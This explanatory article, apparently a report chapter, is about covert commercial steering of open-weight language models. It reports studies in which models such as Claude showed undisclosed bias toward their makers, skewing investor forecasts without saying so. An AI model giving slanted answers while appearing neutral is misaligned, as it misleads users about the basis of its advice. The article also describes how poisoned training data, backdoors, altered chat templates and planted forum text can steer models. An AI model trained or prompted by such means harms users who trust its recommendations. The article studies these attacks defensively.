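# Covert commercial steering of language models through shared open weights

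## How an open-weight model reaches its users

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns in the text it was trained on. Covert commercial steering means deliberately shifting such a model's answers in favour of someone's interest without disclosing it. For example, someone might alter the model behind a shopping assistant so that it recommends one brand of kettle unusually often.

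Open-weight models are especially exposed to covert steering because anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and alter them. A company that offers a model only through its own website or programming interface controls the copy its customers use, whereas several strangers may modify an open-weight model before a member of the public uses it. They usually have ordinary reasons, such as adapting it to a minority language or making it small enough to run on a cheap computer. But someone could use the same techniques to promote a product.

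### Weights and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. Small models may have several hundred million weights, and many models have billions. A training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes, over a very large number of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

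Pre-training is the most expensive stage. The developer starts with random weights and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens, sometimes hundreds, of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned much about language and the world but is poor at following instructions, and may respond to a question with more questions.

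Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. The developer collects pairs of prompts and replies and trains the model to reproduce the replies. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, give the quantity that this training reduces, which in slightly simplified notation is:

loss = −Σᵢ log f(rᵢ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

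Here p is the prompt, rᵢ is the i-th token of the reply, and f is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the reply so far. The loss is high when the model gives the sample reply a low probability, and training lowers the loss by making that reply more probable. The formula doesn't measure whether the reply is true or fair, so if the sample replies praise a brand, training makes praise of that brand more likely. The instruction data is orders of magnitude smaller than the pre-training data but has a very large effect on the model's behavior.

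Preference training usually comes next. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce answers more like the higher-ranked ones. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model picks up the rankers' preferences, including any their employer told them to apply.

### What people do to a released model

Few organisations can afford pre-training, so most others start with a model that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller dataset, and people call the resulting model a fine-tune. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which the user loads on top of the original model. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply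 Chain of AI Systems*, point out that an adapter needs the exact base model on which its maker trained it, since its behaviour on another version is undefined.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models without any further training. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a description of a tool for tracing the ancestry of models, give the formula for one common method:

W = B + Σᵢ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B)

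B stands for the weights of a shared base model and Wᵢ for those of the i-th fine-tune, so the bracket contains only what that fine-tune changed. λᵢ sets how much of the change to keep. Someone might merge a fine-tune that converses well with one that compares products well. The merged model draws on both, and it may also inherit anything else their makers put into them.

Quantisation stores each weight at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A model with seven billion weights normally takes up about 15 gigabytes, but the quantised copy of Mistral-7B that Bin Adil and Aamir examined took up 4.4. The rounding changes most weights slightly and can reduce accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning.

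In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student may see only the teacher's written replies, or also the probabilities the teacher gave to the most likely tokens at each point, which carry more information. Some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples from a teacher to produce a highly capable student, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The student copies the teacher's behaviour, not its weights, so comparing the two models' weights will not reveal the relationship. For this reason, Bin Adil and Aamir exclude distillation from their tool's scope.

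### The rest of the download

A downloaded model includes its weights, settings that describe its architecture, a tokeniser (which cuts text into tokens) and, for a model that holds conversations, a chat template. GGUF, the most common file format for quantised models, stores all of these in a single file.

The chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each speaker begins. It is necessary because a model only continues a sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest site for sharing models, compares two models that are both derived from Mistral-7B but require different markers. Either model would perform far worse with the other's markers.

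One of the roles that a template marks is "system", which is for directions on how the model should behave. These directions, called the system prompt, normally come at the start of the conversation. The deployer (the person or firm that builds the model into a product) usually writes them, and users seldom see them. In the guide's example, the system prompt is an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the model answers the user's question in pirate dialect, although its weights have not changed. An instruction to speak well of a certain kettle would also go in the system prompt.

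The template can also add such a sentence. It runs at every exchange, before the user's words reach the model, and most people assume it only handles formatting. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed in laboratory tests that an altered template can change a model's answers without any change to its weights.

Other settings matter less for promoting a product, but they still affect what the user reads. Temperature, for instance, controls how random the choice of each token is. Two people running identical weights can therefore get different answers, and a fair comparison between two models requires the same prompt, template and settings.

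Anyone checking a model can read its prompts and templates to see what they do. Cesarano and Monperrus call these symbolic artefacts, as opposed to trained artefacts such as weights and adapters, whose behaviour nobody can work out by looking at the contents.

### Poisoned data, triggers and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data to make the model behave as the poisoner wants. The poisoner does not need access to the model. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a plausible route through the contractors who write replies for instruction tuning, often remotely and with little supervision. Someone could pay a few of them to submit slanted replies, and a contractor whose work drew attention could defend it as a matter of style. The developer would then unknowingly train on a mixture of honest and poisoned data. In some of the team's experiments, the poisoned share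 was 0.25%, or 25 examples.

Outsiders can also influence a model through public text, which developers collect in large quantities for pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later entered the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. The case did not involve advertising, but it did involve a released model and a researcher who had no access to the developer's systems.

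A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until its trigger, a particular word, topic or situation, comes up. A saboteur might choose an odd string of characters that nobody types by accident, but someone selling kettles needs a trigger that customers will supply without knowing it, such as a question about kettles. Chaudhari and colleagues needed no special phrase for their attack, and in one version they confined the slanted answers to a single kind of task. A tester who tried such a model only on history and programming would probably not notice the planted behaviour.

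Security tools can flag a suspicious change to ordinary software because the change consists of explicit instructions. But poisoned training examples shape the model's learned behaviour and, as Banerjee and Aarne put it, leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system.

### Open weights without open data

Many people call downloadable models "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" for most of them because the developers do not release the datasets or the training pipeline. A few developers do publish everything.

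The missing training data makes it hard to explain why a model favors a product. Suppose a downloaded model recommends the same kettle in eight answers out of ten. Somebody may have poisoned the instruction data, the kettle may have had glowing reviews all over the web, or the people who ranked the model's answers during training may have liked it. The downloader can print out all of the model's billions of weights without learning which training examples shaped them.

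Publishing a model's training data would help outsiders check how it was made, but would not be enough to prove it. In ordinary software, an outsider can rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result matches the official copy. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because small differences in how chips schedule and round their calculations build up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same training procedure end with different weights. A file's hash, a short code that changes if the file does, can confirm that a download is identical to what the uploader posted, but not how the uploader made it.

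Outsiders can still study an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed service. Researchers can run whatever tests they like, examine the model's internal calculations, and keep a copy that nobody can quietly replace.

### From the laboratory to a shopper

Alder, an invented model used here as an example, reaches its users in four steps. Real routes can be longer. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face and found a family of 147 models across five generations.

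A laboratory trains Alder and publishes it. At this point the laboratory decides almost everything about the model's behaviour, though its data suppliers also have some influence, whether or not the laboratory knows it. The next person sees the weights, the template and a model card, which is a page describing the model and its intended uses. They can test Alder as much as they like but cannot read its training data. Tse and colleagues note that after release, a developer can neither observe how people use the weights nor make them adopt a corrected version.

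A hobbyist then fine-tunes Alder on several thousand conversations about cooking, some of them from a dataset that a stranger had posted, and uploads the result as Alder-Kitchen. The hobbyist could have slanted the model on purpose, or the stranger could have slanted the dataset and the hobbyist passed the slant on in good faith. How much the next person can learn about this depends on what the hobbyist writes down. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes fields for naming the base model and the training datasets, but the uploader fills them in, and a card is not required, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. Laufer and colleagues found cards for about 67% of the 1.86 million models they studied. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier research that found no documented parent for over 60% of models on the site. Someone with both files could subtract Alder's weights from Alder-Kitchen's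 and see which had changed, but would still have to work out what the changes mean.

Another user quantises Alder-Kitchen so that it will run on a laptop. Developers of large models usually release them at full precision, and volunteers commonly make the smaller files that people run. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests putting quantised versions on their own page with a link back to the original. The person doing the conversion could first train the model a little more, or edit the template, and still describe the upload as a plain conversion. Comparing the new file's hash with the hobbyist's would not reveal this, because even a plain conversion rewrites the weights. Quantisation is repeatable, so a suspicious downloader could convert Alder-Kitchen with the same software and settings and compare the results. That takes time and some skill, and the model card is unlikely to prompt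 anyone to do it, since Laufer and colleagues found that model cards tend to get shorter from one generation to the next.

Finally, a small firm that sells kitchen goods downloads the quantised file and builds a shopping assistant around it. The firm writes the system prompt, connects the model to its catalogue and perhaps adds a filter for unsuitable answers. It could use any of these to steer customers, and an auditor with access to its files could read the instruction. The firm itself has little information with which to detect a slant introduced earlier in the chain. It sees a file name, a short card and a download count, which Fogel and colleagues say people treat as an informal sign of safety. It may never have heard of the hobbyist or the stranger whose dataset the hobbyist borrowed. A shopper who asks which kettle to buy sees a chat window with the firm's name on it.

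## What counts as covert commercial steering

A shopping assistant might keep recommending one kettle because someone paid for the recommendation, because the kettle has excellent reviews, or because the assistant has just read a web page that the manufacturer wrote for chatbots to find. The shopper may see the same sentence in every case. Covert commercial steering is narrower than biased recommendation in general, and requires four things:

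- Shift: the model systematically favours a beneficiary (a brand, product, organisation or cause) more than it otherwise would.
- Intent: someone set out to cause the shift, or paid for it.
- Non-disclosure: nobody tells the user about it.
- Placement: the shift is already in the model when the user receives it.

A shift in a model's answers is accidental bias if nobody intended it, and advertising if it is disclosed. If the promotion reaches the model from outside while it is answering, someone has manipulated its inputs.

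"In the model" covers the weights and whatever comes packaged with them, such as an adapter or a chat template. It doesn't cover search results or the deployer's system prompt. The difference between a slanted model and a slanted system prompt may not matter to a shopper, who can see neither, but the deployer knows what the prompt contains and can change it quickly.

### Measuring the shift

The steering effect puts a number on the shift:

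steering effect = P(favours b | C, suspect model) − P(favours b | C, reference model)

Here b is the beneficiary, C is a type of question, and P is the probability that an answer favours b. A tester estimates each probability by asking many questions of that type and counting the answers that favour b.

Suppose the reference model gives Ostrel, an invented headphone brand, as its top recommendation in 20% of its answers about which headphones to buy, and the suspect model does so in 35%. The steering effect is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Subtracting the reference rate matters because Ostrel may make good headphones that a model would often recommend without steering. Someone who tested only the suspect model would not know how much of the 35% was unusual.

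Collecting more answers also makes the estimate more precise. With 100 independent answers from each model, the 95% confidence interval for Ostrel runs from about 3 to 27 points, and with 1,000 it narrows to about 11 to 19.

The tester also has to make several choices that can change the result. "Favours" could mean that the answer mentions Ostrel at all, or that it puts Ostrel first. A question type that is too broad can hide an effect. If the slant applies only to headphones for running, and a tenth of the test questions are about those, a 15-point shift averages out to 1.5 points. The best reference model is usually the one that somebody altered to make the suspect, because the two differ only in the alteration. But if the slant entered earlier in the chain, both models have it and the steering effect is zero.

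### Preferences that nobody planted

Models strongly prefer some companies' products even when there is no sign that anyone paid for the preference. Some of the clearest evidence comes from requests for code that relies on an outside service, such as one for storing files or transcribing speech. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 17,014 prompts and found that they used a few providers, mainly Google and Amazon, far more than the rest. In speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google's service. DeepSeek is a Chinese company with no obvious reason to promote Google, so a commercial motive is a poor explanation.

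In 2% of about 571,000 answers to requests to debug, translate or otherwise work on existing code, the models replaced a service that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to fix a program, and it swapped the open-source speech tool in the code for a paid one from Google. The swap looks like self-promotion, but the team could not see the training data and did not establish a cause. Market share only partly explains which services the models chose. Microsoft had 23% of the cloud market, but its services appeared in 2% of the models' code for cloud hosting.

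Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, came closer to isolating self-promotion. They compared ten models whose makers sell cloud services, or have close ties to a company that does, with three models that have no such ties. As with the steering effect, they measured a difference in rates, subtracting how often the unaffiliated models chose a company's services from how often its affiliated model did. Six of the ten showed a statistically significant preference for their affiliated company's services. The largest was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it rose to 39.2 when the model worked as an agent, building a ten-file project over several steps. Once that model had picked Google for the first file, about 90% of the later files that had no technical need for Google services also used them.

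Even so, Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent. Their reference models come from other companies and differ from the tested models in many other ways. Google may have trained Gemini on good code examples that happened to use Google's services, a possibility Zhang and colleagues also raise.

Consumer brands show a similar pattern, though the evidence is more mixed. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) collected 19,200 product recommendations from three chatbots in the Italian market. Brands in the most popular fifth came up 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, and web search did not change this advantage. In a second experiment, models ranked five product pages. Replacing the real brand and product names on one page with invented ones, while leaving the rest of the text unchanged, lowered the page's rank by an average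 of 0.44 places. The real names were presumably in the models' training data, which could not have included the invented ones.

By contrast, *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports very limited popularity bias across six models. The models often left out large, established brands, and for cordless drills and hiking jackets they leaned towards premium brands. The two findings may be compatible, because Monaco and colleagues counted only brands that at least one chatbot had mentioned five or more times. Their sample would therefore have excluded a famous brand that the chatbots rarely or never mentioned.

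Brand names also seem to matter most when models have little else to go on. In the *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) experiments, models chose known brands almost every time when the products were otherwise identical, but the brands lost this dominance as soon as the products differed in quality. A brand's nationality matters too. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* that Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and other American entities, while DeepSeek was more balanced.

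A high recommendation rate is therefore weak evidence of tampering. An untouched model may well favour a famous American brand, so an auditor unaware of these ordinary biases would accuse many innocent people.

### Models that favour their own makers

A developer has an obvious motive to make its model speak well of the developer's products. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a test for this in its set of 660 prompts designed to draw manipulative behaviour out of chatbots. A model shows what the paper calls brand bias if it makes its own company, model or products seem better than they otherwise would, as when a Meta model asked to rank chatbots prefers Meta's own Llama. Three language models judged the answers. The average rate of brand bias across the 14 models tested was 29%. GPT-4 had the highest rate at 64%, Claude 3 Haiku had 10% and Mistral 7B had 1%.

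Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Their test can't establish that, because it examines only what models write in response to prompts meant to provoke them. GPT-4's 64% can't be treated as a steering effect either, because there is no reference model's result to subtract from it. The judges may also have been biased, since the one from Google's Gemini family was more lenient than the others towards Gemini models.

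All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published DarkBench scores for current ones. The nearest recent evidence is a different kind of test in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). A user said they were thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Only the company's name changed between versions. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. The researchers caution against ranking companies on these results, partly because they developed most of their tests on Claude models.

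A model can have this kind of preference without anyone having decided to promote a particular firm. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports word-association experiments in which models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, it favoured that identity instead. This suggests that models have a general tendency to favour whatever they take themselves to be, which they could have picked up from human writing.

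Users of an open-weight model may not be told who developed it. Someone using ChatGPT knows that OpenAI made it and can discount its praise of OpenAI. Llama 3 70B showed brand bias in 26% of its DarkBench answers, but a customer who uses the model under a shop's name may not know that Meta developed it.

### What disclosure has to achieve

Advertising in chatbots is not covert if the user can tell what somebody has paid for. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that conversational search services were trying out "sponsored follow-up questions" within the chat. The user can tell from the word "sponsored" that someone paid for the question, but not whether the payment also influenced the answer above it.

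Betley and colleagues offer a useful standard for harder cases, which is that a bias is covert if a user who took the model's statements at face value would believe the answer was unbiased. In the investment test, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning but rarely said that it had affected their estimate. Someone who read that reasoning would have some warning, but would not know that the conflict had changed the estimate.

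With a downloaded model, disclosure can also reach the deployer without reaching the user. Suppose a fine-tuner writes on the model card that Ostrel sponsored the work and that the model recommends Ostrel's headphones. A deployer who reads the card knows about the slant, but the shopper never sees the card, so the steering remains covert to the shopper unless the deployer passes the information on. The fine-tuner could instead train the model to label its own recommendations as sponsored, but whoever receives the model next could remove the label with further training or a simple text filter.

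### Changing what the model reads

Many businesses try to influence chatbots without changing the model. Generative engine optimisation is a form of marketing that involves writing web pages so that chatbots will find and cite them, much as search engine optimisation does for search results. Its mildest forms may achieve very little. When Monaco and colleagues had a model rewrite product pages in three styles that such marketers recommend, keeping every fact the same, the pages gained about 0.02 places in a ranking of five. Earlier work had found that marketing could overcome the advantage of known brands, but it had used unverified or fabricated clinical claims.

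Planting new text in pages that chatbots already rely on works better, at least in simulation. Research agents, which run many searches and write up the results as a report, often return to the same few forum threads. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested what would happen if someone added a short plug for an invented business to one of these threads. They added about 13 words to the search results before three open-source agents received them, so nothing false appeared on the live web. When the agents retrieved the altered text, they named the invented business in 38–51% of their reports. In one example, an agent called a fictitious restaurant "highly recommended" for Mexican food near Austin because of 12 words planted in a Reddit snippet.

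Those percentages leave out the runs where the search never returned the altered page. With those runs included, the rate for the most susceptible agent was about 31%. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now rather old model, so the rates may not carry over to current products. But people are trying this outside the laboratory. After an early version of the research came out, a forum for medical supplements recognised that it was a target and changed its moderation practices.

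Sellers of software tools can do something similar. Many AI agents connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and the model picks a tool by reading the names and descriptions. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates a firm whose paid tool has several competitors. In most settings, the model chose the firm's tool for every test query when the tool's name included "best" or its description opened by claiming it was the best in the world. The firm controls only its own tool and has no access to the model.

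All of these methods can be covert, commercial and effective, but they fail the placement condition. This matters in practice because a moderator can delete a forum post, and an assistant with web search switched off will never retrieve it. A preference in the weights is copied with the file, even to a laptop with no internet connection.

### Advertisement embedding attacks

*Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (Guo, Tang and Huang, 2025) describes attacks on both sides of this line. It uses the term "advertisement embedding attacks" for methods of slipping promotional or other unwanted content into a model's answers. It describes two routes, and readers can easily confuse which models were tested on each.

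One way to steer a model covertly is through a website that resells access to commercial chatbots. Whoever runs or hijacks the site can add text to each user's message before forwarding it. Guo and colleagues demonstrated this on Google's Gemini 2.5 by adding instructions to work certain content into its replies without telling the user, along with a list of prepared answers. When the user asked for the best investment advice, Gemini recommended a gambling site. This was manipulation of inputs, because the model's weights had not changed.

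The other route, which is the one that matters for shared open weights, is for the attacker to download a popular model, fine-tune it and upload the result. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3, which took an hour on a single consumer graphics card. They report that the models reproduced almost 100% of the prepared responses. However, they describe the training data as including falsified history and hate speech, and give no example of a fine-tuned model advertising anything. They also did not measure whether the models would favour a brand when answering new questions, which is much harder than reciting a prepared answer.

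As a defence, the researchers added an instruction telling the model to ignore any directions to insert promotions. They say this worked against the middleman route but could not protect against altered weights.

Guo and colleagues also report a real-world case that would be important if confirmed. They write that they first noticed these attacks when they saw people in underground markets distributing models altered to send traffic to gambling websites. But they don't identify a model, seller or website, and the reference they cite for the claim is a 2020 academic paper on poisoning model weights. The claim is worth following up, but there is too little evidence to count it as a documented case.

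### Hard cases

Suppose a headphone maker fine-tunes a model on its own manuals to answer customers' questions, and the model starts recommending the firm's headphones to everybody. This deceives no one on the firm's own website, where customers expect it to promote its own products. But the firm then uploads the model to a model hub as a general guide to audio equipment. The bias is accidental if the firm hasn't noticed it. If the firm has noticed and keeps quiet because the bias helps sales, it now intends the effect, even though it didn't when it trained the model.

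Payment can take forms other than money. A cloud company might give a hobbyist free computing credits, and the hobbyist's next model might then favour that company's services. This counts as steering if the credits depended on that preference, or if both sides understood that they did. If the grant had no conditions, it wasn't payment for the preference, which could be as accidental as the ones in the programming studies. The model's preference could be identical in both cases, so an investigator would need the terms of the grant or the training data to tell them apart.

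A brand could flood the web with fake reviews, knowing that developers will train on them. If a model learns to prefer the brand as a result, the case meets all four conditions even though the brand never modified the model directly, because the preference is in the weights by the time anyone downloads them. Pliny the Liberator's success with DeepSeek R1 shows that this method can work, although that case had no commercial aim. The same fake reviews could also reach an older model through a web search, but that would be manipulation of inputs.

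Covert steering can be hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing, which also ends up in training data. A firm that generates ten thousand reviews it expects no human to read is clearly trying to alter a model, while one that publishes accurate specifications for its customers is not. Much generative engine optimisation falls between these cases, and the definition doesn't settle every instance of it.

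The kitchen shop built its assistant on a descendant of Alder without knowing that someone had slanted the model. The shop is not steering its customers, but they are using a covertly steered model. The definition applies to the model and its history, and one person's intent at any point in that history is enough. Whether the shop has broken the law and what it should do once it finds out are separate questions.

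### Objections to requiring intent

Intent is the most contestable of the four conditions. Shi and colleagues leave it out of their definition of manipulative behaviour in language models, which covers strategies "whether intentional or emergent". They prefer to look at the observable effect on users, because training data, model designs and deployment decisions are opaque and outsiders often can't tell whether a behaviour was deliberate. On this view, investigators can seldom apply a definition that includes intent.

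It is better to keep the measurement of steering separate from any accusation of intent. A tester can report a steering effect of 15 points without saying how it arose. Evidence of intent can come later from contracts, messages or training files, and occasionally from the behaviour itself. For example, a preference that appears only for one product, in one country and at one time of year would be hard to explain as chance.

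Whether a bias is deliberate affects how to look for it. Nobody is hiding an accidental bias, so a test that samples everyday questions may be enough to find it. The same test may be useless against someone working for a sponsor, who can confine the bias to a narrow trigger, run the published tests before uploading the model, and try again under a new name if it is caught. Accidental bias deserves correction too, because a shopper who buys the wrong headphones loses the same money either way. The law may not require proof of intent before it protects the shopper.

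Another worry is that the condition rewards companies for not testing their models. A company that never checks whether its model favours its own products can truthfully say that it didn't intend any slant. Counting companies that discover a slant and knowingly keep it, as with the headphone maker, partly solves this problem, but it still leaves out companies that deliberately avoid finding out. For those companies, a duty to test would do more good than a broader definition of steering.

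In the investment test, Betley and colleagues attribute the bias to the model's own values, which they infer from its behaviour, and they regard such undisclosed influence as a form of misalignment. Developers do shape such values on purpose. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, for example, covers how the model should relate to the company. But a developer could want a model to be well disposed towards it without wanting skewed forecasts for investors. Under the definition, the bias is accidental, even if it benefits the company, unless someone there wanted the skew or found it and chose to keep it.

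## Planting a preference through training data

Anyone who can add examples to a model's training data can make it favour a brand, and may need only a few examples to do so. In one experiment, altering ten of a thousand training examples made a model suggest a particular VPN service in most of its answers about online privacy. The evidence so far comes from laboratory studies in which researchers planted the preferences themselves. None of the studies below reports finding a planted preference in a model released to the public.

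### Why a few examples can be enough

Training makes the sample answers more probable by adjusting weights that the model also uses for all its other answers. Suppose fifty of the sample answers recommend Ostrel, the invented headphone brand. The adjustments that make those answers more probable will also make "Ostrel" more probable in answers to new questions about headphones, because the model processes similar questions in similar ways. A general preference for Ostrel makes all fifty answers more probable, and usually requires a smaller change to the weights than memorising each answer.

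Developers depend on this kind of generalisation. About 10,000 sample conversations can be enough to turn a base model into a useful assistant. A model can learn a habit of naming a brand in the same way it learns a helpful tone from so few examples.

The rest of the training data is mostly about other things, so it does little to cancel the effect. A sample answer about French verbs, for example, does not train the model to make "Ostrel" less probable. Only answers that recommend other headphones do that, and a typical instruction dataset may contain very few of them.

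### Slanted answers in instruction tuning

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with a real brand, McDonald's. They imagined an outsider who can slip examples into a dataset but never sees the model. Their method, AutoPoison, uses a second language model to answer ordinary questions while mentioning the brand. Each poisoned example pairs the original question with the new answer, so the dataset contains no instruction to promote the brand.

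The team trained OPT models of three sizes (350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights) on a public dataset of 52,000 examples, with between 1% and 10% of them poisoned. They then asked the models human-written questions from a different dataset and counted the answers that mentioned McDonald's. The mention rate rose with the share of poisoned examples, and larger models were more susceptible. A cruder method, inserting the words "at McDonald's" at random places in existing answers, had less effect. Because the test questions differed from the training examples in both source and task, the models must have learned a general tendency to mention McDonald's.

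When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, a poisoned model listed McDonald's first, above Ikea and Volvo. When asked for an unpopular opinion, it said that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. That answer raises the mention rate but doesn't promote the brand, so a mention rate can overstate the steering effect.

GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated the poisoned answers almost as highly as the originals, with average scores of 7.95 and 8.07. The models trained on the poisoned answers wrote about as fluently as before. The 1.3-billion-weight model also did no worse on a broad test of knowledge, but this shows little because even the unpoisoned model got only 25% of the questions right, which is what guessing would achieve with four options per question.

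Shu and colleagues also tried an obscure restaurant name, an invented brand called Snake Emporium and a link to a video. All of them worked. The invented brand worked best, possibly because the model had no earlier associations with the name to compete with the new examples. If so, an unknown company could plant its name more easily than a famous one.

### A slant confined to one topic

A user who sees McDonald's in a list of Swedish companies will suspect that something is wrong. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, avoided this problem by limiting the slant to a chosen topic. Their poisoned model behaves as if users had added an extra instruction to their questions:

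M(x) = the answer to x + p, if x is about the chosen topic
M(x) = the answer to x, otherwise

Here x is the user's question and p is the "virtual prompt", such as an instruction to be slightly more negative about a company. The virtual prompt does not appear in the training data or in the conversation. The model learns it from examples whose answers follow it. Someone who audited a shopping assistant by reading its system prompt would not find it.

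The team used Alpaca 7B, a model that other researchers had made by training Llama on 52,000 examples. The team replaced 520 of these examples (1%) with slanted ones on a single topic, trained a new model on the altered set, and asked it 200 other questions about that topic. ChatGPT classed the answers as positive, neutral or negative. The team used separate models for the negative and positive slants, and each row below shows the results before and after poisoning.

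| Topic | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% → 44.5% | 82.5% → 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% → 72% | 82% → 97% |
| Abortion | 10% → 32% | 35.5% → 73% |

The OpenAI results are the most relevant to commerce. Poisoning raised the share of negative answers by 66 percentage points, which suggests that it could be easy to make a model disparage a competitor. It raised the share of positive answers by only 15 points, because the original model already gave mostly positive answers about the company.

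Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to slant negatively because the pre-training data already contained so much about it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly recent subject. The positive results fit this explanation less well, since abortion had the largest positive shift of the three topics, at 37.5 points. How far a model's responses can still shift in a given direction seems to matter at least as much as the amount of pre-training data on the topic.

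When the team added the same OpenAI questions to the training data with honest answers, 4% of the model's answers were negative, so the slant came from the answers, not from extra attention to the topic. Using the AutoPoison approach, the team spread the same number of slanted examples over random questions and got 34.5% negative answers. Openly adding the instruction to every question put to the original model produced 21%. Training this small model on slanted examples therefore worked better than instructing it openly.

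Much smaller amounts of poisoned data also worked. With 52 poisoned examples, 40% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. Using more than 520 examples added little, partly because some test questions were factual and left no room for opinion.

The slant barely affected answers on comparable topics, and GPT-4 rated the models' general answers about as highly as before. Ratings did fall on the chosen topic. For OpenAI, they fell from 7.0 to 4.4 with the negative slant, but only to 6.0 with the positive one. Promoting a brand would therefore be harder to detect with a quality check than attacking one.

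As a defence, the team had ChatGPT rate every training example and discarded the low-rated ones. This removed most of the poisoned examples in most cases and reduced both the positive and negative slants on OpenAI to about the clean model's level. It was less effective against the positive slants on Biden and abortion. Asking the finished model to avoid bias had almost no effect, but people who download models can usually try only that defence because they don't receive the training data.

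### Text planted before pre-training

Outsiders can reach pre-training data more easily than instruction data, because much of it comes from the public web. But the model is trained further before the public uses it, which could erase what it learned from the planted text.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this by training models from scratch. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion weights, and each saw about 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The team tried to plant four behaviours. Writing gibberish, repeating confidential prompts and complying with harmful requests each needed a trigger phrase. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, needed no trigger, so it would affect anyone who asked about the subject.

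The belief manipulation experiment used 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers or Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, with a winner picked at random from each pair. It also used 50 factual comparisons, in which the planted answer was always wrong. The poisoned text was short conversations in which a user compared the two options and the assistant always preferred the winner. Each pair had 40 questions for training and 10 for testing.

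The team did not count recommendations. Instead, they took two ready-made answers to each test question and checked which one the model found likelier. If HP was the planted winner, one answer might say that its printers used ink more efficiently and the other might say the same of Epson's. The attack succeeded when:

P(the answer favouring HP) > P(the answer favouring Epson)

This comparison shows which answer a model favors, but not how often it would give that answer. If a model gives the first answer a probability of three in a million and the second two in a million, the attack counts as a success, although the model would almost never write either. All the questions also named both products. A customer is more likely to ask which printer to buy, and a model might answer that without naming HP or Epson.

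After instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation, a common method of preference training, the poisoned models still consistently favoured the chosen products more than unpoisoned ones did. The gibberish and the repeated prompts also survived this training, but the compliance with harmful requests did not. One likely reason is that safety training directly discourages harmful answers, while nothing in ordinary assistant training discourages favouring HP printers.

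Whether anyone could poison 0.1% of a real dataset is less certain. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, that would mean a billion planted tokens. Zhang and colleagues think it is feasible, and cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia just before the site makes its periodic public copies. That text would make up 0.27% of the dataset they used.

A company promoting one product might need far less than 0.1% of the training data. The team spread that share over at least 50 comparisons, an average of at most two million tokens each, or 0.002% of the data. But they did not test a single pair on its own. The lowest share they tested for any behaviour was 0.001%, which they used to make the model produce gibberish, and that behaviour persisted.

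The models were also weaker than finished products. They completed only 5% of a full training run, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. More training could strengthen a planted preference or erase it.

### What 250 documents can do

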